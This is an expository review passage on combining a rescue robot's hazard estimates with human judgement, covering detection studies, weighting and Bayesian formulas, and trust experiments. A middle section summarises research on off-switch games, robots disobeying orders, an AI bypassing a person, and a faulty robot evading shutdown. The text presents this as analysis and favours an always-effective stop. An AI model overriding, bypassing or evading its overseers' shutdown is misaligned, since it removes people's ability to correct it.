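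Participants found fewer than half of the fire hazards and fewer than half of the electrical hazards, both of which matter to rescuers. They found about 80% of the hazards involving machinery, hand tools and hoisting, but the test included only five of these. The researchers suggest that people are better at finding the kinds of hazard they meet often or hear about in training. If so, rescuers may do well at finding the usual hazards of a house fire but worse in a less familiar place, such as a damaged chemical plant.

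The study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, although one could have been calculated from the eight images without hazards. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell whether the safety professionals were better at distinguishing images with hazards from those without, or just more willing to press the button.

Their 61% is not directly comparable with the 95% that GPT-4o scored in the simulated workshop. Some hazards, such as unsecured gas cylinders, appeared in both, but the mine hazards may have been harder to see.

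*Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* reports 30 hands-on inspections of steel bridge specimens with fatigue cracks that the researchers already knew about. Detection rates were related to the inspector's experience and training, the temperature and how long the inspection took. The researchers also fitted a curve of detection probability against crack length and used it to find the lengths at which inspectors detect 50% and 90% of cracks.

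Such a curve is more informative than a single recall figure, because recall depends on the mix of hazards as well as on skill. If inspectors find 90% of long cracks and 30% of short ones (invented figures), the same inspectors will have a recall of 78% on a bridge where four-fifths of the cracks are long and 42% on a bridge where four-fifths are short. Recall for gas cylinders must likewise depend on how many are half hidden behind a bench, and recall for wall cracks on how many a robot films from across the room.

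Professionals also disagree about how serious the damage is. When 49 inspectors from 25 US state agencies rated the condition of the same bridges from 0 to 9, they gave a single part of a bridge up to five different ratings. The researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. A single inspector's rating would therefore be a poor ground truth for a robot.

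These professionals had time to look around and were in no danger from what they were judging. None was assessing a burning or collapsing building, so their results only roughly indicate how accurate rescuers are.

### People and software on the same images

*Structural Damage Detection Using AI Super Resolution and Visual Language Model* (2025) compares software with human experts on earthquake damage, but without an independent ground truth. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, sorted damaged buildings into four categories, from slight damage to total destruction. It put 5% to 10% of the buildings in the mildest category, 30% to 40% in the next and 40% to 50% in the third. The researchers report that its ratings were very similar to the experts' ratings, on a scale that they call arbitrary.

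Overall percentages like these can also hide errors about individual buildings. If half the buildings in a street are severely damaged, a model could estimate exactly 50% but misidentify which ones, and rescuers could then go to the wrong buildings.

The closest study from search and rescue has better ground truth, but it concerns finding missing people rather than hazards. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the Croatian mountain rescue service, whose members look through thousands of drone photographs for lost hikers. In searches staged in rocky, bushy country, volunteers played the missing people, in typical clothes and poses, and carried GPS locators that recorded their positions. Forty-eight members of the service then each examined the photographs from four searches. For two of the searches, software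 had marked places where it detected a person.

The software found about 90% of the people. Rescuers working alone found 66%, and those who saw the software's marks found 72%. Precision was 53% without the marks and 46% with them. (The paper concludes that the marks improved precision, but its results show the opposite.) If 100 people were missing, these averages would mean roughly 66 found and 59 false alarms without the marks, and 72 and 85 with them. The marks also cut the average time per search from about 25 minutes to 18 or 19.

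The software was clearly better at finding people, but it also raised many false alarms. On an earlier set of images, one of the group's programs found 89% of the people, but only 35% of its detections were correct, which meant about 167 false alarms for every 100 people present. Rescuers might have found more than 66% of the people if they had been as willing to report doubtful shapes.

Rescuers also varied widely around the average. Some found everyone fairly quickly, while others spent a long time on the images and found less than 20%. Qualified experts did much better than the average member. The result is therefore strong evidence that the software could help an ordinary volunteer, but weaker evidence that it would beat the service's best searchers.

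Hazard assessment also requires more than spotting a person in a photograph, which was all this task required. A rescuer who spots a crack in a wall still has to judge whether the wall will fall. Software might be better than a rescuer at noticing the crack but worse at making that judgment.

The rescuers and the software often missed different people. The software detected one volunteer in an open field whom only 12% of unaided rescuers noticed, probably because the volunteer's clothes looked like the surrounding stones or shadows. In another photograph, 44% of unaided rescuers spotted a volunteer whom the software had missed, compared with only 19% of rescuers who saw the software's marks. Gotovac and colleagues think the marks drew rescuers' attention away from the rest of the picture.

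## Rules for combining a robot's estimate with a person's

In the Croatian drone searches, the rescuers found fewer of the missing people than the software did, but they spotted some people the software missed. The less accurate of the two can therefore still add information. How much it adds depends on whether they make the same mistakes and on the rule for combining their answers.

### Weighted averages

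Suppose a robot and a person both estimate the danger level of a room. Each is right on average, and their errors have standard deviations σr for the robot and σh for the person. The correlation between the errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the person's estimate has weight w and the robot's has weight 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

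w²σh² + (1 − w)²σr² + 2w(1 − w)ρσrσh.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (σr² − ρσrσh)/(σr² + σh² − 2ρσrσh).

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts. The table shows the method's results for the invented values σr = 0.1 and σh = 0.2.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Error of the combined estimate |
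|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.089 |

If the errors are independent, giving the person's estimate a small weight reduces the error from 0.1 to about 0.089, even though the person's errors are twice as large as the robot's. A plain average of the two estimates would have an error of 0.112, which is worse than using the robot's alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person's estimate is zero.

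Combining the two estimates helps less as the gap in accuracy grows. In the 2021 simulation by Guo and colleagues in which κ was 3 for the person and 50 for the robot, the best weight for the person would be 4/55, or about 0.07. With that weight, the combined estimate's typical error would be only about 4% lower than the robot's.

The negative weight in the last row follows from the assumptions. When the correlation is that high, the person's error is usually in the same direction as the robot's but larger. If the robot estimates 0.30 and the person 0.45, both are probably too high, and the formula gives 0.25. Relying on a negative weight is risky. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which deals with measurements in general, warns that the correlation must be known accurately when weights are negative. If a team used the weight of −0.33 and the errors were independent,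 the combined error would be 0.149, about 50% larger than the robot's own.

Forbidding negative weights is a simple precaution. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this amounts to treating the errors as less closely related than they appear in the data.

### Learning the weights

A rescue team would have to estimate the weights from past sites, where it can see whether a hazard was present but not what the danger level was. Chance in whether a hazard is present affects both judges' scores equally, so it cancels out of the formula. The weight that gives the best Brier score on average is therefore also the best weight for estimating the danger level.

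Estimating that weight accurately takes many sites, though. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), uncertainty about the weight increases the squared error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the example with independent errors, a weight with a standard error of 0.2 adds 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. This raises the squared error from 0.008 to 0.010, the same as the robot's alone.

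If danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a team would need about 90 scored sites to reduce the standard error to 0.2, the point at which combining the estimates merely does no harm. Few crews will have scores from that many sites for the same person and robot. The others would probably do better with a small fixed weight from pooled training data.

### Bias

The formula also assumes that neither judge is biased. Suppose the person's estimates are 0.2 too high on average. With a weight of 0.2, they raise the combined estimate by 0.04, and its typical error rises from 0.089 to 0.098, so almost all of the benefit of combining disappears.

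Bias in the robot, by contrast, shifts weight toward the person. If smoke makes the robot's estimates 0.1 too low, its typical error rises to 0.141, and the best weight for an unbiased person rises from 0.2 to 0.33. The combined error is then 0.115. The general rule is to add the square of each judge's bias to that judge's σ² in the formula, and to add the product of the two biases to ρσrσh.

Removing the bias before combining the estimates is better and would bring the error back to 0.089. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that such corrections can improve individual forecasts as well as combinations. But the team has to know the bias, and a correction learned in a smoky building would make the robot overestimate the danger in a clear one. If the robot and the person both underestimate the danger, no average with positive weights can remove the error.

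Finally, the formula treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* describes research showing that the best weights can change a lot when one kind of error does more harm than the other. For a rescue, it seems clearer to keep the estimate as accurate as possible and account for the greater harm of a miss only when setting the decision threshold. Otherwise the crew may count that harm twice, once in the estimate and again in the threshold.

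### Combining separate evidence

A weighted average with positive weights always lies between the two estimates. This makes sense for two noisy readings of the same thing, but not for two separate pieces of evidence. If a robot's sensor suggests a gas leak and a firefighter independently smells gas, the combined probability should be higher than either estimate.

Bayes' rule handles this case. It uses odds, which are the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is not. For two reports that are independent once the true state of the room is fixed, the rule is

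odds after both reports = prior odds × robot's likelihood ratio × person's likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that the hazard is present, before either report. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the judge gives that report when the hazard is present than when it is absent.

If 10% of rooms contain gas, the prior odds are 1/9. Starting from that figure, the robot and the person examine separate evidence and each arrive at a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3/7. Each piece of evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives about 1.65, a probability of 0.62, whereas averaging the two estimates gives 0.3. If both had looked at the same photograph, however, 0.3 would be about right, and multiplying by both factors would count the same evidence twice.

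The rule also works for yes-or-no warnings. Suppose the robot has a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, while the person has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. (All these figures are invented.) The robot's warning multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and its silence multiplies them by 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The person's warning multiplies them by 14 and their silence by about 0.32. With the same prior of 10%, the results are:

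| Who warns | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.5 | 88% |
| Robot only | 1.5 | 14% |
| Person only | 0.875 | 9% |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A warning from the person is stronger evidence of a hazard than a warning from the robot, because the person rarely raises a false alarm. The robot rarely misses a hazard, so when it gives no warning, that is better evidence that there is no hazard than when the person gives none. When only the person warns, the two reports nearly cancel out.

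### Acting if either warns, or only if both do

A crew without time to calculate odds might use a simple rule. If it acts whenever either the robot or the person warns of a hazard, it misses a hazard only when both miss it. Assuming their errors are independent, recall is 1 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.985, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24. If the crew acts only when both warn, recall is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, and the false-alarm rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The table applies these rates to 1,000 rooms, of which 100 contain a hazard.

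| Rule | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either warns | 1.5 | 216 |
| Follow the robot | 5 | 180 |
| Follow the person | 30 | 45 |
| Act only if both warn | 33.5 | 9 |

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Following the robot instead of acting only when both warn avoids 28.5 misses and adds 171 false alarms, or six per miss avoided. Acting when either warns avoids another 3.5 misses and adds another 36 false alarms, or about ten per miss avoided. The crew should therefore act when either warns if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, follow the robot and ignore the person if it is six to ten times as bad, and act only when both warn if it is less than six times as bad.

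When a missed hazard could be fatal and the precaution is a minute spent putting on protective gear, acting on a warning from either the robot or the person is clearly best. The choice is much harder when the precaution is abandoning a search while someone may be alive inside, because a false alarm can also be fatal.

These cut-offs depend on how common hazards are. If only 10 of the 1,000 rooms contained a hazard, a miss would have to be more than about 113 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on either warning. A rule that works well in a burning chemical plant may therefore waste a lot of time in an ordinary office building.

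The calculations also assume that the person's mistakes are independent of the robot's. If the person notices none of the hazards that the robot misses, acting on either warning has a recall of 0.95, the same as the robot alone. Smoke could easily make both miss the same hazards when the person is watching the robot's video. A firefighter who can smell the air or knows the building is more likely to catch what the robot missed, even if their overall accuracy is no better. Recording the person's judgement before they see the robot's also helps, because it prevents the robot's mistakes from influencing the person.

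Letting a person screen the robot's warnings is different from acting on a warning from either the person or the robot. The Croatian rescuers who saw the software's marks still missed some people whom it had marked. Following up every mark would have found those people, but it would also have caused many more false alarms.

### Danger estimated from film scenes and words

*Learning to Assess Danger from Movies for Cooperative Escape Planning* (Shree, Allen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses Bayes' rule to combine a robot's estimate of danger with a survivor's observations. The robot has a map of the building and leads the survivor to an exit. It estimates the danger from its camera on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (extreme), and the survivor can add single words such as "smoke" or "collapse".

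Real disaster images are hard to collect, so the researchers took 1,002 images from 15 films and five television shows. Fifteen online workers rated each image and explained their rating with up to three keywords. The most common rating served as the ground truth.

An image-recognition network, VGGNet-13, predicted the exact danger rating for 47.5% of the 101 test images, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was within one level for 79.2%, compared with 52% for guessing. A separate program that estimated danger from a single word was exactly right 37.6% of the time. It rated "fire" as 5 and "darkness" as 2, but "flood" as 4 and "flooding" as 5.

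To combine the estimates, the software uses earlier test results to work out how often each program gives each answer at each true level of danger. Then, for each level, it multiplies the frequencies of the answers the programs gave by the level's prior probability.

| Input | Exactly right | Within one level | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 47.5% | 79.2% | 1.24 |
| Image and 1 word | 46.5% | 78.2% | 1.30 |
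| Image and 2 words | 47.5% | 84.2% | 1.13 |
| Image and 5 words | 48.5% | 83.2% | 1.03 |

One word made the estimate slightly worse. Five words reduced the typical error by 17%, but the estimate was exactly right for only one more image than with no words. The words seem mostly to have made the large errors smaller.

Even this modest gain may be overstated. In the test, software simulated a person's speech by drawing words at random from the keywords of the same online workers whose ratings defined the right answer, so the words were bound to match that answer to some extent. On the other hand, the workers saw only the image, while a real survivor might also smell smoke or hear the building creak.

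The method assumes that each word is independent evidence. If "fire" and four similar words each triple the odds of extreme danger, and a survivor uses all five, the software multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, though the last four words add almost no information. Shree and colleagues warn that redundant words can make the system give the person's report too much weight. Counting words with similar meanings only once could reduce the problem.

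They also tested how the estimates affect escapes from a simulated school with 54 locations and two exits. They gave each location one of the test images and ran 1,000 simulations for each method. The robot repeatedly planned the route with the highest estimated chance of survival and updated its estimates as it saw nearby locations. On average, the full method succeeded 19 percentage points more often than a planner that took the shortest route. Images alone worked better than words alone and sometimes about as well as both.

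In some cases the combined method, with ten words, did better than a robot given the true danger everywhere. The researchers suggest that the combined method overestimated the danger and therefore chose more cautious routes. This explanation is unconvincing, because a planner given the true chances of survival should already choose the safest route. The difference may be due to chance or to a mismatch in the simulation, so the smaller differences between methods deserve some caution too.

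### A score for calling an expert

A robot can also leave the judgement to a person and decide only when to ask for it. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, Situational Semantic Richness, that shows when a scene is complex enough to need an expert operator's attention.

It combines four indicators, each between 0 and 1:

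- **Laser noise**, which can disrupt the robot's navigation.
- **Risk to the robot**, based on the hazard signs its camera detects. Each sign counts for more if it warns of something like explosives, and its contribution falls with the square of its distance.
- **Signs of human activity**, such as phones, keys and bags. These count for more when they are close together.
- **Radiation**, measured by a gamma sensor.

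The software multiplies each indicator S by a weight of e^(S/0.99), adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. An indicator of 0.9 contributes about nine times as much as one of 0.2, so a single strong indicator dominates the total. The score updates once a second and uses the last five readings, which prevents the software from summoning the operator over one false detection.

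The score does not measure danger. Keys and a phone on the floor can raise it when no hazard is present, which is reasonable because an expert should look at signs of a survivor. But a cracked wall with no hazard sign on it would not raise the score, so the operator can't assume that a room with a low score is safe.

Some of the published constants are also hard to interpret. In the paper, a radiation indicator of 1 means a level that can instantly damage the robot, but the formula gives 0.9997 at 2 microsieverts per hour, only about five times the upper end of normal background radiation. The overall score is 0.38 when all four indicators are zero and 0.88 when just one of them rises to 0.2. Unless these constants are misprinted, the score will differ little between a fairly complex scene and a very complex one.

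Ruan and colleagues tested the system on a wheeled robot in a mock disaster site, running it five times through each of 12 combinations of signals. Correlations between the individual indicators and the overall score ranged from 0.22 to 0.91. This confirms that the software responds to changes in its inputs, but some correlation is inevitable because the score is calculated from the indicators. A stronger test would be to ask experts which scenes needed their attention and compare their answers with the scores. The researchers also report that displaying the indicators in a mock rescue helped operators change the robot's level of autonomy more quickly and reduced their workload.

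### Facts and values

All of these rules concern facts, such as whether there is gas in a room, but the decision about what to do also depends on values. Suppose the robot estimates the danger at 0.08, the person estimates it at 0.18, and the person's weight is 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.10. A commander making a routine check might require protective gear for anything above 0.05, but might accept 0.20 when someone is trapped inside and losing blood. The robot's greater accuracy is a good reason to use its estimate, but it doesn't give the robot the authority to decide how much danger is acceptable to avoid a delay.

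This suggests combining the robot's and the person's estimates of danger, then applying a threshold the person has chosen. Combining their recommendations would mix estimates of how dangerous something is with judgments about how much danger is acceptable.

People can't always state their values as a threshold, and a tired commander may give an order that doesn't serve their own aims. Theorists have studied whether a machine should follow such an order.

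### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the person may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of 0.

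If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once. In an invented example, an action is worth +50 with probability 0.7 and −60 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 17 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 35 − 53e, so the robot should still wait if e is below about 0.34. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +50, acting at once is worth 44.5, and waiting is better only if e is below about 0.06. A robot that is more certain therefore has less reason to defer to an imperfect person.

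Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also warn that a robot will be hard to correct if it has too much confidence in its own judgement and ineffective if it has too little.

Later work tested how far the result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

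### The case for some disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to repeated orders. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot infers the person's values from the orders, then either obeys or does something else.

If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It could follow every order, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. For example, if a rescue commander has consistently chosen to spend time on protection, the robot might treat a single order to rush in as a mistake.

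In the model, people make small mistakes often and serious ones rarely. In one version, the probability of a wrong choice is 1/(1 + e^(L/β)), where L is the loss from the mistake and β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 10, a person makes a mistake with a loss of 5 about 38% of the time, and one with a loss of 50 only 0.7% of the time. This poorly describes a rescuer who doesn't know about a gas leak, because they could make the same fatal mistake at every door.

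Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models were wrong. A robot that considered irrelevant factors still did better than an obedient one. A robot that left out factors the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. For example, if a commander heard tapping behind a wall and ordered the robot to take the slow route past it, the order would look like a mistake to software that considered time and injury but not the tapping.

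They propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether each one, taken alone, is consistent with its model. If the orders are often inconsistent with the model, the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this improved results when the model was missing factors and did no harm when it was not. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

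Later results strengthen the case for caution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the same model of human error can still recover how a person ranks possible courses of action if the value of β is wrong, but not if the model is misspecified in any other way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that inferring preferences from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible modelling errors.

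In a rescue, the software could easily mistake a firefighter's knowledge for a preference. If it estimates the danger in a room at 0.02 and the firefighter puts on gear anyway, it may infer that their threshold for wearing gear is below 0.02. But the firefighter may have smelled gas and put the danger at 0.3. Asking firefighters for their threshold, or why they put on gear, would be much safer than inferring the threshold from their actions.

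### When the robot knows things the person does not

Both of these models concern uncertainty about what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the rescue problem because it gives the person and the machine different information about the world.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the AI system knows which one the deletion code suits. If the AI system always waits for permission, the best average result is 1 point. If it runs one type of code without asking and waits for permission with the other, the average is 1.75 points. The system can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its aims.

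The robot or the person can decide alone without any loss if it or they know everything relevant that the other knows. A more accurate robot doesn't necessarily meet this condition, because the rescuer may have a cue that the robot lacks. If the AI system can pass on its entire observation, however, there is a best strategy in which the person always decides. In the file example, this raises the average to 2 points.

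A firefighter at a doorway can't study a robot's raw sensor data, but may not need to. If the robot's evidence is independent of the firefighter's and the only question is whether a hazard is present, the likelihood ratio of the robot's evidence is all the firefighter needs from it. For someone who can do the arithmetic, "This reading is five times as likely if there is gas" would be as useful as the full data, and more useful than just "safe" or "unsafe". Partial improvements in communication have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues prove that letting an AI system send one more type of message can sometimes make it defer less.

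Their model assumes that consulting the person takes no time or effort and that the person is rational. Neither assumption quite holds over a poor radio link in a burning building. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that a robot may also mishear the answer. In one example, an assistant thinks that booking a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant confused "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, asking would no longer be worthwhile. Designers of rescue robots might well want them to pay special attention to the worst case, but Neth adds that machines designed this way may avoid information because it could mislead them.

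A more serious objection is that the robot's own software may be faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its goals that would make it seek a harmful outcome. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond, because the faulty version calculates that it should carry on. If the button always works, the person can get a positive result on average, unless the robot finds a way to avoid situations where it can be switched off.

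The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues wouldn't catch every fault either. Carey gives the example of a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. If the software put entering a room with protective gear and entering without it in the same category, it could correctly predict every order to enter and still send someone in unprotected. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. On a rescue robot, a crew's order to stop would then take effect regardless of the robot's danger estimate or past accuracy.

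## Experiments in which people receive a robot's warning

A formula can weight the robot's and the person's estimates correctly, but in most rescue systems the person hears the robot's warning and then decides. The benefit of the robot's accuracy therefore depends on the person's reliance, or what they do with the advice. Ideally, they would follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raising their trust makes them more likely to follow good advice, but it can also make them less likely to reject bad advice.

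### Explanations and confidence statements

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 160 online workers in the US to play the protective-gear game. Each person played three missions with one version of the robot, which checked every building with a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone. Some versions were always right. Others had a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen, so they called about one building in six safe when it was dangerous. Players found out whether the robot had been right when they entered the building.

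Some players heard only "safe" or "unsafe". Others also heard how confident the robot was, or what each of its three sensors had detected. In their companion paper, which uses much of the same data, Wang and colleagues describe another version that reported on the weapons sensor and the camera but not the microphone. The table shows the results for robots with the faulty camera.

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust in its ability, from 1 to 7 | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
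|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 72% | 52% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 74% | 43% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 87% | 94% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 92% | 97% |

Explanations helped people catch the robot's errors only if they contained a clue to the error. For example, if the camera showed no gunmen but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the robot might still say "safe", but with less confidence. Players who were told about only two sensors had no such clue. They could learn that the camera was unreliable, but they couldn't tell whether there were gunmen in the next building.

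The players' overall results give a rough estimate of how well they separated good advice from bad. Those who heard only the verdict followed it 74% of the time and made the correct decision 72% of the time. Since about one verdict in six was wrong, they must have followed about 78% of the correct verdicts and 57% of the wrong ones. If they had followed every verdict, they would have been right 83% of the time. Players who also heard the robot's confidence followed about 96% of the correct verdicts and 28% of the wrong ones.

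The effect on mission success is less certain. The players who heard only the verdict took part in the first of the study's two rounds, while those who heard the two helpful explanations took part in the second. Everyone whom the researchers excluded for incomplete data came from a group that received explanations. If some of these people gave up because they were doing badly, excluding them made the explanations look better. When the robot was always right, players succeeded in 77% of missions without explanations and in 92% to 95% with them, although their decisions were no better. This difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that something other than better decisions may have raised the success rate.

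In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues used a stronger design. Sixty-one students at a US military college each played eight missions with eight versions of the robot, in an order that varied from student to student. In every mission, the robot assessed 3 of the 15 buildings incorrectly. The table gives the averages.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts followed | 89% | 79% |
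| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Identified the faulty component | 41% | 28% |

Without the confidence statement, students followed about 13.4 of the 15 verdicts and made about 10.4 correct decisions, which is possible only if they followed practically all three wrong verdicts. With the statement, they followed about one of the three. Following every verdict would have made them right 80% of the time, and they did better than that only when the robot stated its confidence.

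Students said they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were less able to say which part of it needed repair (last row of the table). The researchers suggest that students relied on the number and stopped wondering where the verdict came from. A crew that did the same might not realise that a faulty camera had caused several bad warnings.

In some missions the robot also admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it. This had no significant effect on the students' decisions. It seemed to raise trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no confidence statement, but that result was borderline.

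In both experiments, the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, which made it a useful guide to errors. A real robot can be confidently wrong, for instance if smoke affects all its sensors at once. A confidence statement could then make people more likely to follow bad advice, but the experiments did not test this. The participants were playing a game, and only three in each experiment had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

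### A robot that learns how cautious a person is

People may also reject a robot's advice because they weigh safety against speed differently than the robot does. Bhat and colleagues tested whether a robot should learn a person's weights. They used the simulated missions in which a drone reports the probability of a threat and software advises students whether to use an armored vehicle. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points.

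The software represents a person's values by a single number w, the weight they put on health, and gives time the weight 1 − w. In the simulations that Bhat and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 units of health and using the vehicle costs 10 units of time. If the probability of a threat is p, the vehicle is worth using when 10wp is greater than 10(1 − w), or

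p > (1 − w)/w.

The weight therefore sets the person's decision threshold. Someone with w = 0.8 should use the vehicle when the probability is above 0.25, and someone with w = 0.6 when it is above 0.67.

The software estimates w by applying Bayes' rule to the person's choices. It models people as following its advice with probability equal to their trust, and otherwise tending to choose whatever suits their own weights. As an invented example, suppose trust is 0.4, the drone reports a threat probability of 0.6, the software recommends going in without the vehicle, and it starts with equal probabilities for w = 0.5 and w = 0.8. With the simulation's settings, a person with w = 0.5 would use the vehicle anyway about 7% of the time, and a person with w = 0.8 about 57% of the time. If the person does use it, the odds become about 8 to 1 in favor of 0.8.

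If the person follows the advice instead, the odds become only about 2 to 1 in favor of 0.5. Obedience is weaker evidence because the person may simply trust the robot. The actual software evaluates the whole range of weights and updates its estimate after every site. It would err if someone used the vehicle because they had noticed a danger the drone had missed.

Bhat and colleagues ran two experiments in which the software started with different assumptions. In one, with 24 students, it started with no information about their weights. The version that learned and adopted each student's weights raised trust and agreement, reduced reported workload (31 out of 100, against 38 and 40 with the other versions), and made students feel they had performed better.

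The students' measured performance did not clearly improve. The researchers scored each mission by the health and time left at the end, weighted by the student's stated preferences. The average score was 51.6 with the version that adopted the student's weights, and 45.9 and 49.1 with the other two. These differences were not statistically significant, though with only 24 students the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

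For another 30 students, the software began with an estimate of their preferences based on earlier participants, who mostly cared more about health than time. Adapting to each student then made no significant difference to trust, agreement or performance. Students said they were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that did not, perhaps because the adapting version was less predictable. A sensible starting estimate for rescuers in general may therefore be nearly as good as learning each rescuer's preferences.

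The researchers also asked whether shared values matter more when threats are common. They compared threat probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but only with simulated people. A mismatch in values reduced trust at both levels, and much more at 0.7, especially when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot. This is probably because the two disagreed about using the vehicle at more sites. The 24 students faced threats at 23 of the 40 sites, a rate of 0.575, which the researchers count as high risk. The low-threat result therefore comes only from simulated people, who behaved as the software's own model assumed.

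Learning a person's values made the robot easier to work with but did not make its threat estimates more accurate. Higher agreement between the person and the robot is also a poor goal in itself, because a robot is most useful when it changes the mind of someone who is about to make a mistake.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on overreliance on robots is an evacuation study, Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Forty-two volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

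The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In further tests, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

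This result is striking, but only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. All of them followed it, but the true rate for people like them could be as low as about 75%. Following the robot was also more reasonable than it sounds, because a robot that struggles to find a conference room may still have the correct locations of the exits, and there was smoke in the hallway that led to the familiar exit. The people who headed for the blocked room are better evidence of excessive reliance.

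Other experiments have produced much lower rates. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, the Georgia Tech researchers found that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual evacuation experiment run by a group that included one of the 2016 researchers. In this experiment, either one robot led people all the way to an exit, or several robots stood along the route and pointed. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

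| What people had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

The 2016 robot also stood and pointed, so its 100% may be most comparable to the virtual evacuation's 19% in the second row. People in the virtual evacuation clearly noticed the robot's mistakes, but they paid even more attention to the crowd. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also mentions earlier simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

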